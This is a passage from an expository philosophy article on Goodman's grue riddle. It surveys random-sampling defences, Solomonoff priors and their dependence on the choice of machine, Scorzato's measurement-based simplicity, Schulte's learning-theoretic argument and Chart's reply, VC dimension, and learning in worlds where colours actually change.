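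Their account also traces the problem with "listed or blue" to writing the list after weighing the sample. Mass and colour are intrinsic, so this property is too, and a learner who fixed the list before the draw could safely project the property. Few emeralds in the sample would be on the list, and the sample would show roughly how common the property was. To exclude lists written after the weighing, Thorn and Schurz add a rule against projecting a predicate if our grounds for applying it to the sample rest on another predicate that we know has a different frequency in the population. A gerrymandered property is safe to project if the sample affects neither which things have it nor the learner's decision to consider it.

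They still found some advantage for natural categories in small samples. In this simulation, each of a million objects had four measurable qualities, like height or brightness, and the objects clustered around eight prototypes. One set of categories divided the range of the first quality into eight equal slices. The other grouped the objects in the sample into eight clusters of similar things and extended those clusters to the whole population. Small samples matched the population's proportions slightly better for the clusters than for the slices. The difference faded as the samples grew.

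Thorn and Schurz suggest that evolution would favour creatures that use the natural categories. But the simulation does not show that similarity itself makes a category easier to project. For a category fixed in advance, the expected error depends only on the sizes of the category, the sample and the population, as their first simulation illustrates. The natural categories' advantage must therefore come from the sizes of the clusters or from the fact that the clusters, unlike the slices, were fitted to the sample.

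### Observations made in order of time

Neth's premises are reasonable when someone draws emeralds by lot from a vault, where any stone could have come first. They are harder to defend when a learner observes things in the order they occur. No method available before *t* can sample what emeralds look like after *t*, which violates the independence strategy's own condition that the method must be able to reach every member of the group.

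The difficulty is clearest if things can change colour. Suppose you draw ten stickers in random order, five before noon and five after, and the manufacturer printed them all with a dye that is green until noon and blue from then on. You are certain to see five greens followed by five blues, even though the draw was fair. The colour a sticker has when you see it depends on when you see it, so that colour is not observation-independent. Neth's model gives each emerald a single colour, so it excludes this possibility.

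Even a small chance of such a change removes most of the protection against grue. Suppose you give the dye a probability of 1/100 and, if there is no dye, treat every number of green stickers from zero to ten as equally probable. "All green" is then only about nine times as probable as "five green, then five blue", instead of 252 times. Seeing five green stickers before noon does not change those odds.

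One can reply that forecasts rest partly on explanation. We know of no process that would turn every emerald blue at *t*, which is a sensible reason to think the change improbable. But this reason relies on more than random sampling, and a theory that includes such a process would fit everything observed before *t*.

Thorn and Schurz reach a similar limit with an example from Eric Johannesson. A device outputs 0 or 1 for each whole number from 0 to 1,000,000. We test a thousand inputs at random and find that it returns 1 for the even numbers and 0 for the odd ones. The results fit the rule that it does this for every input, but they also fit a rule that gives the opposite output for every untested input. Thorn and Schurz accept that their conditions favour neither rule, and that we can choose between them only if we already have reasonable expectations about what such devices compute. Someone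 predicting the colours of emeralds from their dates is in a worse position, because they cannot test any dates after *t*. They need a reason to give a rule that changes at *t* a lower prior than one that stays the same.

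## Simplicity and the length of descriptions

One possible reason is that a rule that changes takes longer to state. "Green until *t*, then blue" is longer than "always green" because it includes a date and a second colour. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a prior that covers every pattern a computer can produce. Its supporters have presented it as a solution to the whole problem of induction, so it should be able to handle grue.

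### Hypotheses as programs

Write 0 for each green emerald and 1 for each blue one, in the order in which people first examine them. A hypothesis about emeralds then becomes a program that prints an endless row of digits. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a program for zeros forever with one for ten zeros followed by ones. With a later switch, the two programs might look like this in the language Python:

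```
while True: print(0)
```

```
for i in range(1037462): print(0)
while True: print(1)
```

The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string of digits, written K, is the length in bits (binary digits) of the shortest program that prints it. The program runs on a **universal machine**, a computer that can imitate any other computer given the right instructions. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself.

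The **Solomonoff prior** gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting comes from choosing the machine's program by tossing a fair coin for each digit. Each digit has a 1/2 chance of matching, so the chance of getting a particular 10-bit program is 2^(−10). If several programs print the same row, their weights add up. The machine uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

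To predict the next emerald, the learner takes all the programs whose output begins with the emeralds seen so far and works out what share of their weight belongs to those that print a 0 next. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Programs that have printed a wrong digit drop out, and the others keep their relative weights. (Some programs stop printing at some point, so the shares for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Neth describes a way to rescale them.)

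### What a switch date costs

Suppose the shortest program for "always green" is 10 bits long. A program for grue must also contain the number of emeralds before the switch. Picking out one number from about a million takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. If we ignore the few bits needed for "then blue", a program for grue with an arbitrary switch in that range is 30 bits long. Its prior is about a million times lower than that of "always green", and the odds stay at about a million to one until the switch.

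Specifying the number actually takes slightly more bits, because the description must also mark where the number ends. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives an upper limit of about twice the logarithm of the number plus a constant, which for a million is 40 bits plus the constant.

Some switch dates have much shorter descriptions. If the machine has a 5-bit command for powers of two, then 2^20 takes only 10 bits, five for the command and five for the exponent. Grue with a switch after exactly 1,048,576 emeralds would then be only about a thousand times less probable than "always green". Writers on grue have tended to choose dates with short descriptions, such as 1 January 2000, though that date might need a longer description in a calendar with a different starting point.

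There are infinitely many possible switch dates, but their weights 2^(−K) add up to at most 1, so all the grue hypotheses together start out no more probable than "always green". Each date that passes without a change rules out one of them, which makes "always green" more probable relative to the remaining ones combined.

*Law without law* (Müller, 2019), a proposal to derive physics from probabilities of this kind, gives the chance of a different digit after *n* identical ones as about 2^(−K(*n*)), up to a constant factor. For most values of *n* this is roughly 1/*n*, which is close to what Laplace's rule gives after a run of *n* green emeralds. But the chance is higher whenever *n* has a short description. A learner with this prior would think a non-green emerald more likely after exactly 2^20 green ones than after 1,037,462. Such increases keep recurring, because there are always larger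 numbers with short descriptions.

### A machine built around grue

All these lengths depend on the choice of machine. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* lists grue among the problems that Solomonoff's supporters still need to work out in detail, because the wrong hypothesis can be the simpler one in a language that contains the word "grue".

The usual defence begins with the **invariance theorem**. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

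|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

Because U can imitate V, some fixed set of instructions makes U run V's programs. Putting those instructions in front of V's shortest program for *x* gives a program for *x* on U. U's shortest program for *x* is therefore longer than V's by at most the length of the instructions. The same argument holds with U and V swapped, so the constant *c* is the length of the longer of the two sets of instructions.

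The theorem limits the disagreement between machines, but the limit is too loose to guarantee that "always green" is simpler than grue on every machine. From an ordinary universal machine U, we can build a machine V by attaching a device to U's output that leaves the digits alone up to an arbitrary switch, after about a million emeralds, and exchanges 0 and 1 afterwards. V is also universal, because we can make it print any row by running the program that makes U print that row with the digits after the switch exchanged. Müller proves that the machine remains universal under every exchange of this general kind that a computer can carry out and undo. The program that prints endless zeros on U prints the grue row on V.

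| Hypothesis | Length on U | Length on V |
|---|---|---|
| always green | 10 bits | 30 bits |
| green until the switch, then blue | 30 bits | 10 bits |

Each length has changed by 20 bits, which the theorem allows if *c* is at least 20. A learner who uses U favours green by a million to one, and a learner who uses V favours grue by the same odds.

We cannot identify the simpler machine by asking how hard each is to imitate. One might call V unnatural because it has a date built into it, but V's user can make the same complaint about U, because V must undo the exchange to imitate U, and the instructions for doing so must include the date. Müller adds that averaging over all the machines does not give a unique answer either, as Titelbaum's theorem about formal methods would lead one to expect.

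### How many mistakes a learner can make

Solomonoff's prior does have a guarantee that many other priors lack. Suppose a program of K bits prints the true sequence of emeralds. The program starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and never drops out, so the probability that the learner gives to the whole true sequence can never fall below 2^(−K). That probability is the product of the learner's probabilities for each emerald in turn. Whenever the learner gives the true colour a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most K times. Chernov and colleagues state the bound in a form that also counts smaller errors:

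sum over all emeralds of (1 − probability given to the true colour) ≤ K × ln 2

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the sum is at most about 21 if the grue hypothesis is true and its program is 30 bits long. In that case, the learner predicts the wrong colour at most 30 times, however many emeralds it sees.

In practice it would probably recover even faster. The first blue emerald refutes "always green". Two of the surviving hypotheses are that every later emerald is blue and that this emerald is a single exception. Both programs must contain the position of the first blue emerald, so their lengths differ by only a few bits, and a few more blue emeralds should be enough to decide between them. A learner who used Laplace's rule would need to see as many blue emeralds as green ones.

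The guarantee also covers a learner who starts with the wrong machine. If emeralds stay green, a learner who uses V will be surprised when the switch date passes, but it too will make at most 30 mistakes. A gruesome prior is therefore less harmful than it seemed when two learners were counting greens and grues. However, the limit on mistakes depends on the length of "always green" on the learner's machine. If we built a machine with a thousand arbitrary switch dates, its user might make a mistake at each one.

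The learner cannot tell from the bound when its mistakes will come. Chernov and colleagues note that the prior covers too many possibilities to allow useful statements about accuracy at a particular moment. They do prove a bound on the errors still to come after a given record. This bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe the true process given the record, plus the complexity of the record's length. For example, if someone sees the same complicated picture again and again, the original bound allows about six million errors, but the new one drops to a small constant after a single viewing. The new bound helps less with grue, because a record of green emeralds contains no sign of the switch. Even if the switch comes immediately after the record, so that the record's length gives its position, the bound still includes the roughly 20 bits for that length.

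### Whether the choice of machine stops mattering

Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that grue is a "small-*n* effect". Here *n* measures the size of a learning problem, for instance the number of bits needed to describe one case. As *n* grows, the descriptions of hypotheses may grow polynomially or exponentially. A change of vocabulary hardly affects that rate, because someone who speaks only of grue and bleen can define "green" once and reuse the definition, which adds only a fixed length to the description. The exception is a language that cannot express some ideas at all. For example, Newton's mechanics might look like a huge table of numbers to someone who has never heard of differential equations.

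Aaronson grants that the choice of words could still matter for predicting the colour of emeralds. It matters just as much when the theory is large. Suppose a complete science takes 100,000 bits on U and 100,020 on V, and a rival science in which emeralds turn blue at the switch takes 100,020 on U and 100,000 on V. The lengths differ by only 0.02 per cent, but the odds depend on the 20-bit difference, not the percentage. The learner using U therefore favours the first science by about a million to one, and the learner using V favours the rival by the same odds. Aaronson also thinks that "grue" goes against the grain of the world, like a programming language that offers an odd formula in place of multiplication, and that no analysis of language alone could explain why. This seems right, but a learner before *t* needs some way to find out which words fit the world.

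A different defence is that learners using different machines will eventually agree. Under standard conditions, two learners with different Solomonoff priors are each certain that their predictions will converge as the evidence grows. Müller proves a related theorem about regularities, which covers any yes-or-no test that a computer can run on the record so far and that the record can always go on passing. If the record has passed such a test often enough, it will very probably pass it next time.

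The theorem covers a test for green and a test for grue, and the record passes both before the switch but cannot pass both afterwards. Müller resolves the conflict by pointing out that the theorem applies only in the long run. The regularity with the shorter description becomes established sooner, and the grue regularity would become established only well after the switch, if the colours had in fact changed. But which description is shorter depends, again, on the machine. Müller accepts this and counts something as a prediction of his theory only if it holds for every universal machine. The colour of the next emerald does not meet this condition, so on this view there is no single correct probability that it will be green.

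Neth points out that convergence conflicts with another common defence of the Solomonoff prior. No program can compute the prior, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that prints a given string, but supporters reply that one can approximate it, for instance by ending the search after a fixed time. Neth then uses a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam, which applies to any learner whose probabilities a computer can work out. Suppose each emerald has whichever colour the learner gave the lower probability, or either colour if the probabilities were equal. A program can generate this sequence by running the learner and applying that rule, yet the learner will never predict it better than by guessing.

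Every computable approximation therefore fails on some computable pattern, and different approximations can fail on different patterns. Two people who approximate the priors of U and V are not guaranteed ever to agree, and on some sequences more evidence could drive them further apart. Supporters cannot have both guaranteed convergence and a usable prior. One may reply that the approximation is only a tool for reporting probabilities that the learner really holds, but Neth doubts that any physical learner could hold probabilities that no computer can work out.

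Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, questions whether simplicity contributes to the guarantee at all. The bound on errors depends on the weight the prior gives the true hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state it for any positive weight *w*, with ln(1/*w*) in place of K × ln 2. Short programs have a better bound because the prior gives them more weight, and a prior that favoured long programs could give some of those a better bound. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the weights of the hypotheses. The choice of machine therefore does not independently support the weights.

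The advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior as closely as possible gives little guidance either. Sterkenburg shows that any computable prediction method, including one that predicts blue emeralds, counts as an approximation for some universal machine, because we can design the machine to run that method first. Sterkenburg recommends asking which biases a learning method has and where they are appropriate, and applies this approach to the preference for simple functions in trained neural networks.

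### Counting only what instruments can measure

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) accepts that a theory's length is meaningless if we may choose any language. We could let the symbol Ξ stand for a combination of quantities that equals zero exactly when a whole theory is true. The theory then becomes "Ξ = 0", and no theory could be shorter. He therefore restricts the language by what people can measure directly.

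Scorzato assumes that a single direct measurement always gives a central value and a margin of error that is convex in Gärdenfors's sense, so it has no gaps or dents. A thermometer may show 20 degrees, give or take one, but not "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose someone examines an emerald for the first time very close to *t*. The spectrometer gives a small range of colours and the clock a small range of times, so the result is a single box on a chart of colour against time. If the clock cannot show whether *t* has passed, the same result in grue terms splits into two boxes, one for grue and one for bleen. We can still measure grue by combining a colour reading with a clock reading, but by this standard the measurement is indirect.

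A critic may ask why nobody could build a device that detects grue directly. Scorzato considers two ways to try.

- The device could secretly measure colour and time and convert the results. To report one unbroken range, it would have to include possibilities that the original readings excluded, or else leave out some that they allowed. Either way it would be less accurate.
- The device could respond to some new physical quantity. But other things stay green after *t*, and the theory must describe them too, so it would need the new quantity in addition to the old ones. That makes it longer.

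He then defines the **epistemic complexity** of a theory as the length of its assumptions in their shortest equivalent formulation, in any language. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. This excludes "Ξ = 0" in most cases, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex margin of error. One theory is preferable to another if it is more accurate or shorter, and no worse in the other respect. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" fit the evidence so far equally well, but the green theory is preferable because the grue theory needs an extra step to define "grue", which makes it longer.

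Scorzato also gives an argument that does not depend on what happens close to *t*. If someone finds a drawer of green emeralds long after *t*, with no record of when they were first examined, nobody can tell whether they are grue or bleen. He compares this to a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters could shorten the theory by inventing a word for everyone except people who say they have lived there, and adding that the people it covers rarely lie. But to use the word throughout science, they would need every survey ever taken to have asked about Bielefeld.

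He says that refuting the proposal would require a theory that scientists agree in rejecting but his rule keeps, or one that they accept but his rule excludes. He knows of no such case. Two variants of grue pose a harder test for the rule than the original does.

Goodman also gave a version of the marble example that uses the hundredth marble instead of a date. Clocks have margins of error, but someone who numbers the draws knows for certain whether a marble was the ninety-ninth or the hundredth. If a colour scale swaps red and blue from the hundredth draw on, each marble still gives a single unbroken range, as it does on the ordinary scale, so convexity gives no reason to call the swapped scale indirect. Scorzato could point to marbles whose numbers nobody recorded, but an experimenter could write the number on each marble.

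The other variant is a gradual change. Suppose emeralds keep a hue of 140 degrees until *t* and then move towards blue by one degree a year, so that they count as blue forty years later. Define "drift-hue" as ordinary hue before *t*, and afterwards as ordinary hue minus one degree for every year since *t*. Emeralds then keep a drift-hue of 140 degrees forever. If the clock is accurate to one second, uncertainty about whether *t* has passed changes the drift-hue by about three hundred-millionths of a degree. We could widen the margin of error by that amount to make it convex, and the loss of accuracy would be too small for any spectrometer to detect. "Emeralds keep their drift-hue" then seems as short as "Emeralds keep their hue".

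Scorzato could answer that leaves and paint do not drift, so a science based on drift-hue would need extra words for them. This is a sensible reason to reject the hypothesis, but it depends on comparing emeralds with other things and only a little on convexity. It also assumes that leaves and paint will keep their colours after *t*.

The proposal still improves on merely counting symbols, because it explains why sudden changes at a particular time are awkward to build into a scientific vocabulary. Scorzato takes the preference for short theories as a working assumption and asks only whether it matches scientists' choices. He does not claim that short theories are more likely to make true predictions.

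## Which rule of projection is sure to reach the truth

Even if nobody can show that the next emerald is more likely to be green than blue, projecting "green" might be part of the best strategy for eventually finding the truth. Researchers in **formal learning theory** develop this idea by studying which rule a learner should follow, instead of which hypothesis the evidence supports. A rule specifies what to conjecture after every possible series of observations. It is **reliable** if a learner who follows it would, in every world they consider possible, reach the true hypothesis after finitely many observations and then never abandon it.

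Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, traces the approach to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wanted to justify a way of estimating how often an outcome occurs in the long run. If the outcome's frequency approaches some limit, then estimates that always equal the frequency observed so far will approach that limit too. Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam extended this kind of justification to other hypotheses in the 1960s. The cognitive scientist Mark Gold reached the same idea independently while studying how people acquire language.

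### The natural rule and the gruesome rule

Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, applies the approach to a version of Goodman's riddle with infinitely many switch dates. The emeralds are numbered in the order in which people examine them, and any that nobody examines are ignored. All emeralds are **grue(*t*)** if those before number *t* are green and those from number *t* on are blue. The learner considers only the possibilities that all emeralds are green or that all are grue(*t*) for some *t*.

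| World | Emeralds in order (G = green, B = blue) |
|---|---|
| all green | G G G G G … |
| all grue(1) | B B B B B … |
| all grue(2) | G B B B B … |
| all grue(3) | G G B B B … |
| and so on for every *t* | |

Schulte compares two rules.

- **The natural rule:** conjecture "all green" as long as every emerald has been green. If the first blue emerald is number *t*, conjecture "all grue(*t*)" from then on.
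- **The gruesome rule:** as long as every emerald has been green, conjecture that the switch comes with the very next one. After four green emeralds, for example, conjecture "all grue(5)". Once a blue emerald appears, do the same as under the natural rule.

The natural rule is reliable. If all emeralds are green, the learner is right from the start. If all are grue(*t*), emerald number *t* is blue. This refutes every other hypothesis on the list, so the learner adopts the true one.

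The gruesome rule also reaches the truth in every grue(*t*) world, one emerald sooner than the natural rule. But if all emeralds are green, a learner who follows it moves from grue(1) to grue(2) to grue(3) forever, predicts the colour of every emerald wrongly and never conjectures the truth. A sceptic who refuses to go beyond the evidence also fails in that world, since no number of green emeralds proves that all are green.

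This argument does not depend on treating any grue hypothesis as ill-formed or improbable. The sceptic is still right that the next emerald may be blue after any number of green ones. A learner who follows the natural rule will settle on the truth but may never know it has done so. Schulte quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer.

### Counting changes of mind

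A learner can be reliable and still behave very strangely. It could conjecture that emerald number 1,000,001 and all later ones will be blue, keep to this through a million green emeralds, and only then start to follow the natural rule. Schulte points out that we can change any reliable rule's conjecture for one particular series of observations to anything we like, and the rule will still be reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), last revised in June 2026, attributes this objection to Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon, who concluded that long-run success gives no guidance in the short run.

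Learning theorists reply by adding a second goal, to reach the truth with as few changes of mind as possible. They compare rules by the most changes each might require in any of the possible worlds. The natural rule requires no changes if all emeralds are green and one if all are grue(*t*), so its worst case is one.

Now consider a learner who sees one green emerald and conjectures "all grue(3)".

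1. The second and third emeralds are green, which refutes the conjecture.
2. If green emeralds keep coming, the learner must at some point conjecture "all green", or the rule would not be reliable. This is the first change of mind.
3. The next emerald is blue. The learner has to give up "all green", which is the second change.

The same thing can happen to anyone who projects a grue predicate after seeing only green emeralds, whatever its switch date. A reliable learner who wants to be sure of changing their mind at most once can therefore conjecture only "all green" as long as every emerald seen has been green, though they may wait before making any conjecture, and the goal doesn't determine how long.

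A third goal, speed, rules out waiting. A rule is too slow if some other reliable rule reaches the truth at least as early in every world and earlier in at least one. A learner who waits for ten green emeralds before conjecturing "all green" is slower than the natural rule if all emeralds are green, and no faster in any other world. Speed alone would not rule out a first conjecture of "all grue(3)", because a learner who starts with it reaches the truth sooner if it is true. But only the natural rule meets all three goals, as Schulte (2001) proves with Kevin Kelly in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*.

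### What the count leaves out

It is not obvious that a learner should care about the total number of changes, because some changes are improvements. In favor of avoiding changes, Schulte mentions Thomas Kuhn's point that scientists who abandon a theory have to retrain and replace their equipment, and philosophers since Plato have valued true beliefs that last. The Stanford entry describes a refinement by Konstantin Genin and Kelly that singles out regressive changes, in which a learner gives up a true hypothesis for a false one. The entry calls avoiding these changes even more important than avoiding changes in general.

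The goal of never abandoning a truth does not favour projecting green. A learner could project grue(1) through grue(100) in turn, drop each one only when a green emerald refutes it, and then conjecture "all green" until a blue emerald turns up. Such a learner might change their mind a hundred times or more without abandoning a truth. The argument for the natural rule therefore also needs the premise that it is bad to exchange one false hypothesis for another. That premise is reasonable if each change is burdensome, but it is a weaker reason than the wish to keep a truth once one has it.

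The count is also a poor guide to how long a learner will be wrong. If the switch comes with the millionth emerald, a learner who follows the natural rule believes a false hypothesis through 999,999 emeralds. Schulte proves that no reliable rule can limit the number of false conjectures in a problem like this one. The natural rule does limit false predictions about the next emerald to one, far fewer than Solomonoff's bound allows, but only because the learner has excluded nearly every possible sequence from the start.

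Suppose someone has seen a thousand green emeralds and must bet on the color of the next. If they say "blue" this once and follow the natural rule afterwards, they will still settle on the truth. The objection to saying "blue" is that it may lead to an extra change of mind later. That doesn't make green more probable, and it gives someone who will never examine another emerald no reason to bet on green.

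### One switch date or infinitely many

The argument does not favour green in Goodman's original example, which has a single switch date. If the only possibilities are "all green" and "all grue(*t*)" for one fixed *t*, the learner can wait for emerald number *t* and then know the answer without changing their mind. If the learner must answer at once, either hypothesis could turn out false at *t*, so starting with either one risks exactly one change of mind.

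A longer list of dates does not completely break the tie. Schulte considers lists that end with some last date *m*. With three dates, a learner who must name a hypothesis at once can start with "all green" or "all grue(3)" and need at most one change. Starting with "all grue(2)" may require two changes, because two green emeralds refute it and leave "all green" and "all grue(3)", which only the third emerald can tell apart.

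Projecting green is the single best rule only when there is no last possible switch date. If a grue hypothesis is true, the first blue emerald will refute every other hypothesis. Evidence can never single out "all green" in this way, because infinitely many later switches always remain possible. A learner who hopes to find out that all emeralds are green must conjecture it at some point while other hypotheses remain open, and it is best to do so from the start. Schulte includes every date because a learner who reached the last one on a list could always consider another. This seems fair, and it makes the infinite version a better model of our situation than one with a known last date.

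### The same worlds in other words

The argument is the same whether the learner speaks of green or of grue. If the switch comes at the fifth emerald, a grue speaker describes the all-green world as four grue emeralds followed by bleen ones, but the stones are the same. The same emeralds refute the same hypotheses, and a learner who follows the natural rule changes their mind at the same moment in both languages. So a grue speaker who accepts Schulte's list of worlds and shares the goals should also expect the fifth emerald to look green to us.

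This is an advantage over measures of simplicity that count words or symbols, but it holds only if both speakers accept the same list of worlds. David Chart showed how much depends on the list by constructing a riddle in which the same standard favours projecting "grue" from a sample of green emeralds. Schulte explains in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously* that Chart's riddle uses "gruegr" predicates, under which emeralds are green up to some point, blue for a while and then green forever.

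A small example shows how such worlds reverse the result. Suppose the first four emeralds are certain to be green, and the learner considers only the following worlds possible.

| World | Emeralds in order |
|---|---|
| all green | G G G G G G G G … |
| all grue(5) | G G G G B B B B … |
| blue from 5, green again from 6 | G G G G B G G G … |
| blue from 5, green again from 7 | G G G G B B G G … |
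| and so on for every later return to green | |

A learner who starts with "all grue(5)" needs at most one change of mind. If the fifth emerald is green, only the all-green world is left. If it is blue and a green one appears later, that green emerald identifies the true world. If the emeralds stay blue, the learner's first conjecture was correct.

A learner who starts with "all green" may need to make two changes of mind. If the fifth emerald is blue, the learner must drop "all green". If the emeralds stay blue, the learner must eventually conjecture "all grue(5)", because that may be true, and must drop this conjecture too if a green emerald then appears. So before the fifth emerald, if all those seen have been green, a learner who wants to limit changes of mind should project "grue(5)" or stay silent.

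A grue speaker who followed Schulte's recipe in their own vocabulary would list one world where all emeralds are grue and others where emeralds are grue up to some point at or after the fifth emerald, and bleen afterwards. Using the recipe in another language produces a different list, even though translating the conclusion into another language doesn't change it.

### What Schulte's reply concedes

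Chart concluded that the theory does not solve Goodman's problem, and that we should ask about the set of possibilities in which a hypothesis appears. Schulte replied that Chart's construction was "rigorous and correct" but confirmed that the theory works as intended. Schulte took Chart's riddle as proof that the theory has no bias towards green. Traditional theories of confirmation relate evidence to a hypothesis. Schulte's relation also includes the set of alternatives under investigation, so its results can change when that set changes.

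Schulte also distinguished choosing among a given set of hypotheses from deciding which hypotheses to take seriously. The theory addresses only the first problem. Schulte used the grue(*t*) hypotheses because they appear in Goodman's writings, and did not claim that they were simpler or more worthy of testing than others.

This reply is consistent, and it fits Titelbaum's conclusion that evidence favours one hypothesis over another only relative to something the reasoner brings. But it leaves most of the riddle unsolved. Two learners can see the same green emeralds, both want to reach the truth with few changes of mind, and still make opposite predictions because they began with different lists of worlds. The theory gives neither of them a reason to adopt the other's list.

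Adding more sequences to the list does not settle the matter, because the favoured rule depends on which sequences are added. If a blue spell can begin at any emerald and may or may not end, starting with "all green" takes at most two changes of mind, while starting with "all grue(5)" may take three. Schulte proves more generally that if the colour may change up to *n* times, a learner can find the true sequence with at most *n* changes of mind, and that among the fastest reliable rules only those that project "green" from green emeralds achieve this. But a grue speaker could instead allow up to *n* changes between grue and bleen, which picks out different sequences and favours "grue". If every sequence is allowed, no rule is reliable. There are uncountably many sequences, but a rule can produce only countably many conjectures because there are only countably many finite records.

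### Simplicity and statistical learning

The theory defines simplicity without reference to words or programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks hypotheses in rounds. The first round gives rank 0 to every hypothesis that some finite series of observations would establish by refuting all its rivals. The next round sets these aside and gives rank 1 to every hypothesis that could be established in the same way against the rivals that remain, and so on. A higher rank number means a simpler hypothesis. A learner who minimizes possible changes of mind may adopt a hypothesis only if it is the single simplest one that fits the evidence.

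In Schulte's riddle, every grue(*t*) hypothesis has rank 0 and "all green" has rank 1, so "all green" is simpler. In the example with worlds that return to green, five green emeralds would establish "all green", which therefore has rank 0. Only "all grue(5)" has rank 1, so it counts as the simplest hypothesis. This definition does not require choosing a universal machine, but simplicity now depends on the choice of worlds in a similar way.

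Statistical learning theory gives the same answer to Schulte's riddle with a different goal, which is to keep expected prediction errors low. It measures the flexibility of a class of hypotheses by its **VC dimension**, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of cases for which the class has a hypothesis to fit each possible combination of outcomes.

- The class that contains only "all green" has dimension 0, because it cannot fit even one blue emerald.
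- The class of all grue(*t*) hypotheses has dimension 1. It can make the third emerald green, with a switch at the fourth, or blue, with a switch at the second. But it cannot fit every combination for two emeralds, because no grue(*t*) hypothesis makes an earlier one blue and a later one green.

When both classes fit the data, the theory favours the less flexible one, which is "all green". The philosopher Daniel Steel proved that formal and statistical learning theory give the same result for a whole class of problems that includes Goodman's riddle, even though one is designed to limit changes of mind and the other to limit errors. But the result still depends on how we set up the problem. A class that contains only "all grue(5)" also has dimension 0, so green has the advantage only if we group all the switch dates together.

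The measure has had less success with modern machine learning. *Statistical learning theory and Occam’s razor* (2023) reports that the theory seems unable to explain how deep neural networks generalise.

Statistical guarantees also usually assume that observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. This creates the same problem as in random sampling, because a learner who applies the guarantees to later emeralds must already assume that the source will not change.

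## What can be learnt in a world where things do change colour

If emeralds really do turn from green to blue, and perhaps back again, guarantees that assume an unchanging source no longer hold. A learner may still predict well, depending on how the changes occur. This section covers four kinds of world.

- **One shared date:** every emerald changes at the same moment.
- **Separate dates, stable rate:** each emerald changes at its own moment, but the chance of a change is the same every day.
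- **Changes with a signal:** something else that the learner can observe accompanies the change of colour or comes before it.
- **No rule:** the changes have neither a signal nor a stable rate.

### One date for all emeralds

If all emeralds change colour together on a single date, examining more of them beforehand does not help predict that date. If a learner assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of bringing the change, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/1002 for a change on the next day after 1,000 days without one. This probability should be the same whether the learner watched one emerald or a million over those days, because emeralds that change together provide only one observation a day. It also depends on the assumption that every day has the same chance, and there are no earlier changes to test that assumption against.

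After the date, the learner can quickly discover the change. If every emerald turns blue, one look at an old collection is enough. On Goodman's definition, the old stones stay green and newly found ones are blue, so the learner must see a few new stones. "All emeralds are grue" is then the right generalisation to project, but the only change it predicts has already happened.

### Separate dates and a stable rate

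Suppose each emerald has the same chance *h* of changing colour every night, whatever the other emeralds do and however long it has had its present colour. A learner watches 100 emeralds for 100 nights, which gives 10,000 opportunities for a change, and counts 199 changes. By Laplace's rule, its estimate of *h* is (199 + 1)/(10,000 + 2), or about 0.02. The estimate's typical error is √(*h*(1 − *h*)/10,000), or about 0.0014, so the learner knows the rate quite accurately.

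The forecast "same colour tomorrow" is then right with probability 1 − *h*, or 0.98. No other forecast based on past colours does better, as long as *h* is below one half. If *h* were above one half, the learner should predict the opposite of today's colour.

A learner still cannot predict when a particular emerald will next change. The chance that it next changes on night *n* is (1 − *h*)^(*n* − 1) × *h*, which is never more than 2 per cent. The average wait is 50 nights, but an emerald that has been green for 200 nights is no more likely to change tonight than one that turned green yesterday.

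Forecasts are also less reliable for nights further ahead. The probability that an emerald has its present colour after *k* nights is ½ + ½(1 − 2*h*)^*k*, which is the probability that it has changed an even number of times.

| Nights ahead | Chance of the same colour, if *h* = 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 35 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.51 |

Every green emerald in this world will turn blue on some date, so some grue-like hypothesis is true of each one. The learner should still project "green" to the next day, because it cannot tell when a given emerald will change. A Markov-exchangeable prior lets it learn by counting changes instead of colours.

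The riddle also applies to the rate. A rate of 0.02 until *t* and 0.5 afterwards fits everything the learner saw before *t*. A learner that has learnt the rate can cope with changes of a kind it has already seen, but only by assuming that the rate will stay the same.

### Changes that something else reveals

Stuart Armstrong's imaginary planet Chiron Beta Prime has several small green suns that are always visible and one large blue sun that rises and sets. Emeralds always look green there. Diamonds look green when only the green suns are up and blue when the blue sun is up too. The inhabitants call things that change colour in this way "grue". They know that diamonds are grue, so they can identify some grue stones with a simple hardness test, without knowing the time or the stone's present colour. Swinburne's claim that a person must find out the date to apply "grue" therefore fails on this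 planet.

Anyone there who had seen diamonds only while the blue sun was down would be correct to project "grue", but projecting "green" would prove wrong at the next blue sunrise. We would call the diamonds white because they reflect both green and blue light, and this lasting property explains why their appearance changes. On another of Armstrong's planets, a large green sun rises and sets while small blue suns stay up, and the useful word is "bleen".

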